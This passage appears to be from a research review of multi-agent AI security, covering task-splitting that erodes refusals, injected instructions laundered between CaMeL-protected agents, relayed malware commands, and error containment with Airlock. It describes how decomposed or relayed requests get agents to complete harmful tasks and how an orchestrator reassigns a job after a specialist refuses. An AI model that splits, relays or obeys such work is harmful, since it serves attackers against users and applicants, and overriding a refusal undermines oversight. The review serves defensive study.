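*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes training a model to forget everything outside one subject. Further training on 400 examples of ordinary instructions brought the success rate of attacks back to about 40%, which suggests that the original training had hidden the harmful abilities without erasing them. A company could easily undo such a limit by accident, because 400 examples is a small update.

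Developers could instead train a narrow model from the start, only on its own subject. In the same study, a model trained this way scored nearly 0% because it never learnt basic language. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, suggest more generally that a model may need to learn simpler skills before it can learn a harder one. They trained small networks to determine whether 16 particular digits, each a 0 or a 1, contained an odd or an even number of ones. When the training data also included the simpler problem of checking four digits at a time, 27 of 40 networks learnt the full task. None of the 40 trained only on the full task learnt it, even after two billion examples.

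They call the task fairly contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text. A language agent probably needs broad training, since reading an application form draws on much of what a general model knows.

A general model can also be narrowed by pruning, which means removing parts of it. Michaud and colleagues found that different skills often shared the same parts of their small networks. Even after they pruned as much as they could while keeping the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back some of the unwanted one. An extra training step that concentrated each skill in fewer parts solved this in the small networks. They then pruned a language model with a billion parameters, aiming to keep its ability to write Python. Removing parts at random worked as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python, so the skill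 didn't appear to be concentrated in any one place. They did not measure which other abilities the pruned model kept.

*Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) found that models pruned to translate out of English were still good at translating into it. This is useful for anyone who wants a small translator, but it shows that pruning only loosely limits what a model can do.

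Leaving material out of the training data has a stronger effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical passages from otherwise general data. For their largest filtered models, matching an unfiltered model on medical text would have taken about 7,000 times as much computing power. Removing passages harmed other abilities less than removing whole documents did. However, the result is a general model with one gap, which is nearly the opposite of a narrow model.

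Retraining the model closes even that gap. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) found that a model relearned a filtered subject after seeing a few per cent of the usual amount of text about it. *DETER* (2026) tested several ways of making medical knowledge harder to restore, in models with up to about a billion parameters. Retraining overcame all of them within the study's attack budget.

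These retraining results matter most for models that anyone can download and modify. The dishonest applicant can only type into a form, so the tests with adversarial prompts are more relevant to the recruiting assistant. But no limit on abilities would stop this attack, because the messaging agent has to be able to write and send messages, and that is the only ability it needs to send the list of candidates to a stranger.

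## Experiments on harmful requests split among specialists

The attacks in the last section mostly came from outsiders trying to turn an agent against its user, but sometimes the user is the attacker. Permissions help much less then, because the agents hold them to serve that user. The main protection left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which works only when the model recognises a request as harmful.

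Suppose a dishonest recruiter tells the assistant to find the applicants with disabilities and reject them. A general agent reads the whole request and may well refuse. If the work is split among specialists, the orchestrator could ask the database agent which applicants have requested interview adjustments, then ask the messaging agent to send those applicants a polite rejection. Neither specialist has a reason to refuse, because an honest recruiter might give either instruction.

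### Combining models that are safe alone

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed that splitting a job between models can get around refusals even when every model behaves as its developer intended. One of their tasks was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus could write the program but refused to include the flaw. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model, would include the flaw but usually couldn't write a program that worked. When Claude wrote the program without the flaw and Llama then added it, the pair succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, while neither model managed more than about 3% alone. Llama did no better when it did both steps itself, so the gain came from combining the two models.

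Claude received an ordinary programming question, so it is hard to see what it should have done differently. But people in that experiment had planned the split to get around the refusal, whereas an orchestrator in a company's assistant does not divide work for that purpose.

### Thirteen arrangements of the same model

A study published in April 2026 tested whether even an ordinary orchestrator weakens refusal. The researchers kept the model and the harmful requests the same and changed only how the agents were arranged. The harmful requests were 100 browser tasks (such as phishing and defamation), 44 desktop tasks (such as fraud and harassment), and 160 requests to write malicious software. The researchers also gave every arrangement harmless tasks to see how well it did ordinary work.

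One of the 13 arrangements is a single agent. Three pair an orchestrator with one executor that holds all the tools, and three have an orchestrator directing two, three or four specialists. With four specialists in the browser, for example, one can only click and another can only fill in forms. The other six change which agents communicate or which parts of each other's work they can see.

Each harmful request ends in one of four ways. The system refuses at the planning stage, refuses during execution, takes some harmful actions without completing the task, or completes it.

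With GPT-4o in the browser, a single agent completed the harmful task in 10% of cases. An orchestrator with one executor did so in 3% to 5%, and an orchestrator with two, three or four specialists did so in 38%, 27% and 31%, respectively. On 100 tasks, the increase with specialists is too large to be chance, but the differences between two, three and four specialists could easily be chance.

The problem did not show up on the 42 harmless browser tasks. The single agent completed 39 of them, and the arrangements with specialists completed 40 or 41. A company that compared the designs only on harmless tasks would probably choose the specialists.

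### Why the refusals disappeared

Each specialist started with a fresh context that contained only the orchestrator's latest instruction. An instruction to type a sentence into a numbered box doesn't reveal that the finished email will be fraudulent. With four specialists in the browser, the system refused during execution in 2% of cases.

This explains why the specialists didn't stop the harm, but not why the orchestrator didn't, since it received the whole request. The single agent refused 75% of the harmful browser tasks at the planning stage, while the orchestrators with specialists refused only 40% to 45%. The researchers suggest that the orchestrator concentrates on dividing up the work, so no agent judges the job as a whole. Their explanation fits the orchestrator's instructions, which were to choose the next specialist. No agent in any arrangement had instructions about safety.

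An orchestrator with one executor may refuse more often than a single agent because it has to plan the whole job before the executor starts. In the two arrangements where the orchestrator gave the executor a complete plan, GPT-4o refused 90% to 94% of the browser tasks at the planning stage. But in the same kinds of arrangement, Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, refused about half of the tasks at that stage, down from 82% as a single agent.

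Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested the effect of subtask size more directly. Their 300 desktop tasks have harmless instructions, and the danger comes from what the agent finds or causes along the way, such as a phishing email. On 80 of these tasks, they varied how many steps an orchestrator running GPT-5 could hand over at once. It refused 5 tasks when each subtask had at most two steps, and 15 when it handed over the whole job. A longer subtask can reveal more of the job, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money rather than just typing a username.

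The wording of a subtask also affects refusals more than the role assigned to the model. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) put harmful questions to QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, which failed to refuse 10% of them. Adding a role such as planner or writing assistant raised this to between 13% and 22%. When they replaced the questions with subtasks for each role, the model failed to refuse 51% to 76% of them. These figures overstate the harm, because the researchers counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, and some of the subtasks may have been harmless.

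### Coding and desktop tasks

In the April study's coding tasks, GPT-4o wrote the malicious program more often in every multi-agent arrangement than as a single agent, including the arrangements with one executor. The single agent wrote it in 9.4% of cases, while groups of two, three and four specialists did so in 25.6%, 23.8% and 17.5%.

The agents that carried out the work refused in up to 38.8% of cases here, far more often than in the browser. This is probably because an agent can infer something about the purpose of a malicious program from being asked to write part of it, but can infer almost nothing from being asked to click a button. These refusals only partly made up for the drop in the orchestrators' refusals, from 84.4% to as low as 13.8%.

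The desktop results for GPT-4o are weak evidence about safety, because it completed at most 2% of the harmless desktop tasks in any arrangement and so may have failed at harmful ones through incompetence. The share of harmful tasks it completed rose from 4.5% with a single agent to at most 9.1% with specialists, or from two tasks to four.

GPT-5.4 was better than GPT-4o at using a desktop, but it completed fewer of the harmless tasks with specialists (22% to 28%) than as a single agent (42%). It also completed more of the harmful tasks than GPT-4o did, 11.4% as a single agent and 6.8% to 13.6% with specialists. With only 44 harmful tasks, these results are no reason to think that either design was safer.

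### Communication and shared memory

The arrangements with an orchestrator form a star, in which every message passes through the centre. The researchers also connected the four specialists in a chain, where each agent passes its work to the next, and in a mesh, where any agent can delegate to any other. The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the harm:

| Environment | One agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
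|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Coding | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Desktop | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

The mesh may have done well in the browser because its agents could see the overall goal and refuse for themselves. It also completed fewer harmless tasks than the star, 81% compared with 98%. In coding, the chain ran from design to writing, review and testing. The researchers think this normal sequence made a harmful request look like a legitimate specification by the time it reached the later agents.

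Letting agents see more of each other's work did not reliably reduce harm. The researchers gave agents in the star and the mesh either a private memory of their own earlier reasoning or a full record of everyone's actions and reasoning. Of the six combinations of topology and environment, only the coding mesh showed a steady fall in completed harm, from 20.6% with private memory to 15.0% with the full record. In the coding star, the full record raised completed harm from 17.5% to 23.8%. Most of these changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. Language models did most of the scoring, and a final check of a tenth of the remaining logs found errors in 7% of that sample, which the researchers corrected.

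No arrangement was safest for every kind of task. The star topology was the least safe in the browser but the safest of the three for coding and desktop work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of multi-agent systems, likewise concludes that the same design can raise or lower risk depending on the model, the protocol and the agents' roles.

### Better-trained models

GPT-4o dates from 2024. The choice of model made more difference in the browser than the arrangement did:

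| Model | One agent | Orchestrator and one executor | Orchestrator and specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 3–5% | 27–38% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 29–34% | 35–42% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 11–23% | 34–40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 0–2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 0–5% | 2–3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0–3% | 1–3% |

GPT-5.4 also completed none of the malicious programs as a single agent or in any arrangement with an orchestrator and private memory, and it completed at most 1.2% in a chain.

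However, the rate of completed harm understates how much the arrangement affected GPT-5.4. When its orchestrator gave one executor a structured plan in the browser, refusals at the planning stage fell from 93% to 61%. In another 25% of cases, the system took harmful actions without reaching the goal, compared with 3% for a single agent, and some of those actions could have consequences outside a test.

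When GPT-5.4 was run with specialists, its orchestrator refused 91% to 97% of the browser tasks before any specialist received an instruction. The model's good results therefore depend on one agent that receives the whole request and identifies it as harmful.

### When the attacker splits the task

An attacker can remove that protection by splitting the job before any agent sees it. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested this on 253 harmful office and computing tasks, using newer models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They gave an agent each task either whole or as a series of harmless-looking subtasks, and cleared the agent's conversation history between subtasks, as if each had come from a different account.

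Six of the seven models refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks, but only 6% to 17% of the divided ones. The share of harmful tasks they completed rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. When a divided attack failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake, so more capable agents might complete more of these attacks.

This is not an argument for general agents, because the agent in these tests was a general agent with all the tools. It had the same blind spot as a specialist once its history was gone. The comparison with the April study is also imperfect, since Kothamasu and colleagues' subtasks were meant to conceal the harm and an ordinary orchestrator's are not. (A later section covers real cases of attackers dividing up harmful work.)

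A provider could look for harmful patterns across a user's recent requests, but this fails if the attacker uses several accounts or several companies' models. A company running its own recruiting assistant is better placed to spot them because it can record every request each recruiter makes.

### Passing on the purpose

One remedy is to tell every specialist the purpose of the whole job. The most closely related tests suggest that this can help, but only if the specialist gets the original request.

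Ding and colleagues chose 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had consistently refused as a single agent but had never refused when an orchestrator directed it. They then gave the single agent different versions of each task:

| What the agent received | Harm completed |
|---|---|
| The user's original instruction | 27.9% |
| The full list of the orchestrator's subtasks | 79.1% |
| A purpose that the model inferred from that list | 86.1% |

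A single agent did badly at refusing even when it could see every subtask, so the loss of refusal doesn't require several agents. Turning the request into a list of steps was enough to cause it. Asking the model to work out the purpose from those steps did not restore the warning signs. The gap between the two designs is exaggerated because Ding and colleagues picked the tasks where it had been largest.

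Some existing systems do pass on the whole task. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) compared several designs, all running GPT-4o. Magentic's orchestrator gives specialists one small action at a time, while LangGraph's gives them larger tasks with the full context. The single agent completed 46% of harmful web tasks, Magentic 33.6% and LangGraph 16.8%. Both divided designs were therefore safer than the single agent on these tasks, the opposite of the April study's browser result for specialists.

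Most of LangGraph's advantage came from its orchestrator, which stopped 52% of the tasks itself, compared with 3% for Magentic's. In both systems, the specialists stopped about a third of the tasks that reached them. These similar rates might still favour passing on the whole task, because the tasks that got past LangGraph's orchestrator were probably harder to recognise as harmful.

The whole system also has to honor a specialist's refusal. Arora and colleagues describe a LangGraph run in which one specialist refused a job and the orchestrator gave it to another, which completed it. This happened in only 1.4% of LangGraph's runs and 4.7% of Magentic's on a set of risky coding tasks. Magentic also sometimes carried on after its planner had refused to write a plan. A designer could prevent both failures by having ordinary code end the job, or call a person, whenever any agent refuses.

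The recruiting assistant could pass on the purpose of the request and still keep the separation that protects against a dishonest applicant. The software could copy the recruiter's own words to the messaging agent without copying anything from the applicants' records. The messaging agent's input would then show that the six rejections were for people with disabilities, and the agent could refuse to send them.

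## Experiments on errors and instructions that pass between agents

The messaging agent can safely act on the recruiter's purpose only if it can tell the recruiter's words from an applicant's. In the ordinary divided design it can't, because the orchestrator mixes the two in one paragraph. An attacker can use that paragraph to get past agents that are each well protected, and an honest mistake can pass between agents the same way.

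### How protected agents form an unprotected system

Peters-Gill and colleagues gave all three agents in their applicant experiment the protection of CaMeL, in which a planning model fixes an agent's actions before any model reads untrusted data. They planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address, then asked for the usual summary for Julie. The attack succeeded in three steps:

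1. The database agent's planning model wrote a program that queries the records and returns them. It never saw the records.
2. The orchestrator's planning model wrote a program that requests the records, has a separate reading model summarise them, and pastes the summary into an instruction to the messaging agent. It never saw the summary.
3. The messaging agent received the finished instruction with the planted text inside. It treats its caller as its user, so it showed the whole text to its planning model as a trusted request. That model wrote a program with two actions, a chat message to Julie and an email to the outside address.

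The first two programs were the same with and without the attack. Even the messaging agent followed its own rule, because it planned only from what its user had told it. The text stopped counting as untrusted when it passed from one agent to the next, which the researchers call boundary laundering. A company that tested each agent separately would have found nothing wrong.

CaMeL can also enforce rules about where data may go, but these were off in the experiment. A rule limiting email to company addresses would have stopped this leak, but a rule based on where the data came from might have missed it, because the handoff turned a labelled value into ordinary text.

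### When protecting each agent is enough

Protecting each agent does stop attacks that depend on redirecting the agent that reads the planted text. In OMNI-Leak, an earlier attack, the attacker plants an instruction in a public database to make the database agent query a private one as well. With CaMeL in every agent, the attack failed in all five trials, and ordinary queries still worked. Five trials are too few to rule out a success rate of 40%, so the better evidence is CaMeL's design, which keeps the planted text away from the planning model.

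Protection fails when a later agent receives the text as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data has this weakness. If the agent with that tool has another agent below it, some request will lead it to put the tool's result into an instruction to that lower agent. If it has only a parent, the parent can put the result into a second instruction to the agent with the tool. The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough to do these things when a user asks.

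The proof shows that an unsafe request exists, but not how often people make such requests. If the recruiter asks how many people have applied, the answer goes from the database agent to the orchestrator and back to the recruiter, and no agent receives it as an instruction. The request to send Julie a summary is unsafe because its last step puts applicants' words into an instruction.

### A separate channel for data

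The paper's remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every call from one agent to another into an instruction and a set of named values. For example, the messaging agent's planning model would read "send the attached summary to Julie" and write a program that fetches the summary only when it sends the message. The software that runs the orchestrator's program rejects any call whose instruction depends on a tool's output. Each value also keeps its record of where it came from, so a rule about private data still applies after the value has passed through several agents.

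As with CaMeL in a single agent, planted text can still distort the summary. It can also influence which of two steps comes next, if the plan already contains both. For example, if the recruiter's request produces a plan that emails a referee whenever a reference is missing, an applicant can trigger that email by leaving the reference out.

The current software can also miss indirect dependencies, such as a value that a program sets only when some untrusted text meets a condition. The protocol covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one parent, so it doesn't yet apply to agents that share a memory or message each other freely.

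To measure the protection, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools in AgentDojo among two to four specialists under an orchestrator. They first checked whether this made the tasks harder. Without attacks or CaMeL, the five models completed an average of 68% of the 97 tasks, both with a single agent and with specialists. This is one of the few reliability comparisons in which permissions were also divided among the specialists.

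They then ran 949 attacks on each model in each setting. Each cell in the table gives figures for no CaMeL, CaMeL in each agent, and multi-CaMeL, in that order. The last column comes from AssetOpsBench, a set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks without attacks.

| Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, divided AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AssetOpsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 73% → 66% | 88% → 82% → 80% |
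| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0% → 0% | 69% → 54% → 53% | 88% → 67% → 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% → 0% | 78% → 38% → 25% | 81% → 64% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% → 0% | 76% → 42% → 27% | 76% → 55% → 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% → 0% → 0% | 28% → 13% → 7% | 64% → 21% → 27% |
| Average attack success | 12.9% → 0.2% → 0% | | |

The 0.2% is about nine attacks out of 4,745, which seems very few for a weakness that the paper proves is always there. Those few were all cases of boundary laundering. The number is probably low for several reasons. The attacks came from a benchmark for single agents, so none targets a handoff. An attack's text also has to reach an instruction, and the model reading it may drop it on the way. And with CaMeL in each agent, GPT-4.1 completed only 38% of its tasks even without an attack, so many runs may have failed before any text reached a second agent.

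The 0.2% is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker who knows the design could do. Peters-Gill and colleagues give a similar warning about GPT-5.5, whose score of zero without any protection may reflect only the attacks in the benchmark. The applicant experiment doesn't give a better estimate, because it shows one successful attack without measuring how often the attack works. The study also didn't attack an undivided agent, so it can't show whether dividing the tools made the unprotected system safer.

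### What the protection costs

The paper's description of the performance loss as modest for the strongest models is accurate for the step from CaMeL in each agent to multi-CaMeL, but less so for the total loss. Fable 5 lost 20 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, and GPT-5.5 lost 21 on the divided AgentDojo. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks on the divided AgentDojo, perhaps because it recognised a security test, so its low scores there are partly misleading. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell from 91% to 84%.

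With multi-CaMeL, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most security but lost around 50 points of task completion. GPT-5.5 lost 21 points, although no attack in the benchmark had succeeded against it even without multi-CaMeL. Using multi-CaMeL with a strong model is therefore justified only if you expect better attacks than the ones in this test.

Most of the failures happened because each agent committed to a plan before seeing any data. Some of the successes look doubtful for the same reason. In one task, the agents had to read two people's websites and send each person feedback. With CaMeL in each agent, the orchestrator pasted a whole web page into its instruction, and the messaging specialist followed the malicious instructions planted in the page. With multi-CaMeL, the attack failed and the feedback was sent, but the planning model had written it before any agent opened the sites.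 The feedback included praise for the "clean design" of a page that contained little more than an email address and the attack.

### Requests from another agent

Most agents in use have no such protection, so their safety depends largely on how the model responds when another agent asks it to do something harmful. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 18 models that were current in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The harmful request was to run a command that unpacks and runs malware, giving an attacker control of the computer.

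The command arrived in one of three ways: a user typed it, the agent found it hidden in a document, or one agent found it in a document and passed it to a second agent that could use the computer's terminal. The researchers tried six wordings of the attack, with up to three runs each.

| Source of the command | Models that ran it at least once | Combinations of model and wording in which it ran |
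|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 | about 74% |
| Document | 15 of 18 | about 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | 81% |

The paper's best-known figure is that 100% of models were vulnerable to another agent, but it counts a model as vulnerable after one success in as many as 18 attempts. The last column is a fairer measure, and it shows only a small gap between a user and another agent. The gap between a document and another agent is larger, and very wide for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro never ran the command when it read the document itself, but ran it with five of the six wordings when another agent passed it on. For Claude Opus 4, the number of wordings that worked rose from one to five.

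Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the wording changed along with the sender. When the command came from a user or a document, it was surrounded by odd or shouted text, such as an order to ignore everything the model knew, which may well have made models more likely to refuse. The second agent usually received the bare command, and its instructions told it that other agents would call on it to complete operations. No test had a user send the bare command, so the results fit a simpler explanation, that the first agent removed the warning signs. Orchestrators also removed warning signs from the harmful requests described in the previous section.

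A smaller test shows how narrow tools can add protection. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool meant only to run ping, a program that checks network connections. When the attack came from a user or a document, all three models added the malicious command after the network address, and the tool ran it. In the two-agent version, the second agent took the address and dropped the rest, so every attack failed. But when the tool ran a more flexible program, which searches for files and can start other programs, the attack worked on all three models again. A tool can be less narrow than its name suggests. A ping tool that accepted only addresses would have stopped the attack in either design.

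The closest newer evidence is indirect. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 resisted nearly all the attacks in the divided AgentDojo without CaMeL, even though planted text in that test sometimes reaches an agent through another agent. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) cites a study of 19 models in which capable models adjusted their trust to signs of another agent's competence, while weaker ones trusted too readily. That study concerned delegation rather than malware, and a competent agent may still pass on an attacker's words. The 100% figure is best read as a result about mid-2025 models.

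### Measuring attacks through messages

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared attacks through messages with attacks that enter by other routes. Their system has six agents that analyse companies' financial filings, including an orchestrator and one that checks regulatory compliance. They tried 14 kinds of attack, each with 50 different texts. They counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its intended role, such as skipping a compliance check or corrupting a result that other agents use.

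| Where the attack enters | Instructions as the only defence | With tool permissions limited by role | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 43% | 34% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 31% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Overall, as reported | 31.2% | | 4.2% |

The second column is the most relevant to narrow agents. In the test, limiting each agent's tools stopped every attempt to use a tool outside the agent's role. It also reduced attacks through tool results and the orchestrator, but made no difference to attacks through messages. The theory of containment predicts this pattern.

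The other three defences are signed messages that record their origin, filters at every agent's boundary, and software that looks for unusual patterns of communication. Signing alone reduced attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%, which is surprising because a signature proves which agent sent a message, but not that its contents are harmless. If the orchestrator copies an applicant's planted sentence into its instruction to the messaging agent, it will sign that instruction like any other. Multi-CaMeL avoids this problem because it tracks where the text came from as well as who sent it. Paul and Nandy credit the signatures for the reduction, but the origins recorded in their system's messages may have helped in the same way.

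These numbers should be treated as rough for other reasons too. Paul and Nandy ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024, and reported the highest of the three success rates. The 31% is therefore closer to a worst case for old models than to a typical rate. They revised failed texts until they got past the agents' instructions, but kept the 50 texts fixed after that, so the attacks were not adapted to the new defences. They cite a review in which adaptive attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time.

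The arithmetic is also puzzling. Weighted by the number of attacks in each group, the figures for all four defences average 3.2%, not 4.2%. The average of four success rates based on 50 attempts each must be a multiple of 0.5%, so it can't be 1.2%. The defended figures must come from some other calculation. The large drop is probably real for these particular attacks, but little can be concluded from the exact rates.

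None of these tests measures how far an attack can spread. As Paul and Nandy recount, Lee and Tiwari showed in 2024 that a planted prompt can copy itself from one agent to the next. Lupinacci and colleagues point out that this spread relied on the agents' surroundings as well as on direct messages. Attacks can also be delayed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes documents that corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. Among 116 papers, the survey found no benchmark that tests attacks that build up across sessions. If the recruiting assistant keeps notes from one day to the next, a planted sentence that has no effect on today's summary could still cause a leak next month.

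### Errors without an attacker

Agents can also pass on unintentional mistakes. In several of the AssetOpsBench runs, a specialist couldn't find data for the machine or dates that the orchestrator had named, so it returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates. The orchestrator had already fixed its plan and carried on as though it had the right data. In the same way, the recruiting assistant could send Julie last year's applicants.

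*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) studies how to stop such an error after it has begun to spread. One of its test systems runs a smart home. A planner sends out a device schedule with one wrong entry. An assistant reads the schedule, answers questions and controls a desk lamp. An automation agent controls two other devices and never reads the schedule.

Much like Muruaga's system, this one gives each agent no more permissions than its parent, but the error still spreads. The assistant is allowed to read the schedule and control the lamp, so the commands it sends based on the wrong schedule are within its permissions and consistent with the blast radius theorem.

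In the main comparison, an alert identifies the faulty schedule 15 seconds after the assistant starts work. By then the assistant has typically sent seven wrong lamp commands, and without intervention it will send 13 more. Cancelling queued commands would achieve very little because the assistant has not issued the later ones yet. The table shows what happened after the alert under each response, averaged over five runs.

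| Response to the alert | Wrong lamp commands | Answers based on the bad schedule | Commands from the unaffected automation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, smallest cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule had no effect because the assistant had already read it. Blocking all device commands protected the lamp but also stopped the automation agent, which had been working correctly.

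Airlock works from a record of which agent read what. It starts from the faulty schedule and traces forward to every agent that read the schedule or anything derived from it. Full quarantine pauses all those agents. The other version calculates a minimum cut, the least disruptive set of restrictions that separates the bad data from every protected device. Here it only had to remove the assistant's permission to control the lamp. The assistant could keep answering questions, but its answers were still wrong.

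In this case, tracing was no better than stopping the faulty agent's team. The team consisted of the agents that the error had reached, so stopping it had the same effect as full quarantine. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, an even simpler response, blocking the schedule, saved all 45 answers in every run. Both versions of Airlock saved an average of nine, because they stopped the assistant from reading the schedule in only one run out of five. After the late alert, no response produced any correct answers, because the error was in the assistant's memory and none of the responses repairs memory.

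### When tracing does better

Tracing is more useful when an error crosses from one team to another. Zhan and colleagues tested this in seven-agent workflows, where the agents were ordinary programs following fixed plans, not language models. Blocking the faulty output prevented all further harm in 3 of 54 runs, and stopping the faulty agent's team did so in 15. Stopping every task that the plan placed after the fault worked in all 54 runs, but it typically preserved only 38% of the healthy work at risk. Both versions of Airlock also worked in all 54 runs. In a typical run, the full-quarantine version preserved 83% of the healthy work at risk and the smallest-cut version preserved 100%.

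The researchers also ran Airlock with language models and real lamps. The agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar that contained one wrong booking. Every model that read that booking acted on it. After the alert, agents running on Qwen 3.8 sent 60 wrong lamp commands or announcements without containment, and none with either version of Airlock. When the error began with the main planner, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered. With the smallest cut, the assistant answered five correctly and got the one about the affected room wrong.

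These results give some support to dividing work among agents, though not for the usual reason about permissions. The automation agent could keep working because it had its own context and had never read the schedule. If a general agent had done all the jobs in one context, that context would have included the wrong entry at every step, and a cautious tracing system would have had to treat everything the agent did as suspect. Zhan and colleagues didn't test a general agent, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

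### What Airlock takes for granted

All the comparisons above begin with a correct alert that names the source of the error. In a separate test, Airlock's built-in detectors caught 35 of 36 faults, but those faults all involved agents exceeding their permissions or time limits. A wrong schedule breaks neither rule, so catching it requires a different check. Even a working alarm may not stop the agents. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, monitoring flagged the agents' activity, but the run continued.

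An alert may also point to a symptom rather than the cause. In all 36 runs where the researchers reported only the first visibly wrong result, Airlock ranked that result as the most likely source and the true source second. Acting on the first choice contained the error in 27 runs. In the other nine, the true source had also sent output to other agents, which kept running. For the recruiting assistant, an alert about Julie's summary might stop the messaging agent but leave a misread record in the database agent, which would make the next report wrong too.

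Airlock also needs a complete record. Agents have no direct access to devices or to each other, so every message and action has to pass through software that logs it. Anything that takes another route is missing from the record. The design also depends on no agent trying to evade the record, so it addresses faults and simple injections rather than a determined attacker.

Airlock can stop too much even when it has a complete record, because the record shows what an agent read but not whether the agent used it. In a trial with three coding assistants revising a document, an outdated version reached a reviewer three times, and Airlock eventually marked 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board as affected. It kept reacting while the assistants repaired the problem, because an agent has to read the bad text to correct it.

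The record also has to arrive in time. With 63 agents, the central coordinator received entries between 27 and 91 seconds late in a typical run, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided further harm after the alert. The coordinator never reported an error as contained when it wasn't, but many of the wrong actions were over before it had a record of them.

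## Studies of execution records: can failures be traced?

Most of Airlock's containment tests began with an alert that correctly identified the source of the error. In practice, an investigator or a program has to find that source first.

Advocates of narrow agents expect that dividing work among them will make failures easier to trace. If Julie's summary lists a rejected candidate as hired, an investigator can read the outputs of the database agent, the orchestrator and the messaging agent, in that order, and stop at the first wrong one. If each agent's input and output follow a written definition, a program could do much of the checking. A general agent may do the same work in one context, with no fixed point where an intermediate result must be complete and correct.

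This procedure needs a complete record of what each agent received and produced, and a way to tell the step that caused the failure from later steps that only repeated the error. If the failure is a leak, the company will also want to know who authorised the email, and even both of these together may not show that.

### What the record has to contain

Many logs record what the agents wrote but not what they read. Such a log would show the messaging agent's false sentence, but not whether the orchestrator's instruction already contained it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues found the same gap in earlier benchmarks for failure attribution, which omit the inputs and context that developers use when debugging. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, records the full execution. According to *ReplayRCA* (2026), TraceElephant shows that full traces and reproducible environments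 improve attribution.

Dividing work among several agents adds ways to lose records. Entries can go missing when the agents write to one log, and agents can influence each other through a shared file that the log doesn't cover. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) measures the effect of unrecorded influence on a system of the same name, which works out who was responsible after something goes wrong. The tests included simulated factory accidents. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination off the recorded channel, the system missed some of the responsibility (0.157 on its scale), but it never assigned too much to anyone in 1,200 trials.

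A record can also be false, and a later section describes a real incident with altered transcripts. In Audita, each agent signs its messages, and software seals them into a log that nobody can change unnoticed. Forged entries had no effect on Audita's conclusions when it used this log, but caused it to blame an innocent party in all 450 trials when it used an unsigned copy. A gateway could sign a general agent's tool calls in the same way, so this protection doesn't require several agents.

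### Finding the step that caused a failure

An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can carry on. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

The 2025 Who&When benchmark tests whether a language model can find such a decision. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, experts marked the responsible agent and the earliest error that played a decisive part in the failure. The best method in the original study identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

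The model's accuracy depended heavily on how it read the log. When it read the whole log at once, it identified the agent at fault in 54% of cases and the step in 12.5%. When it judged one step at a time, it identified the agent in 35% of cases and the step in 25.5%. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses these results as a baseline.

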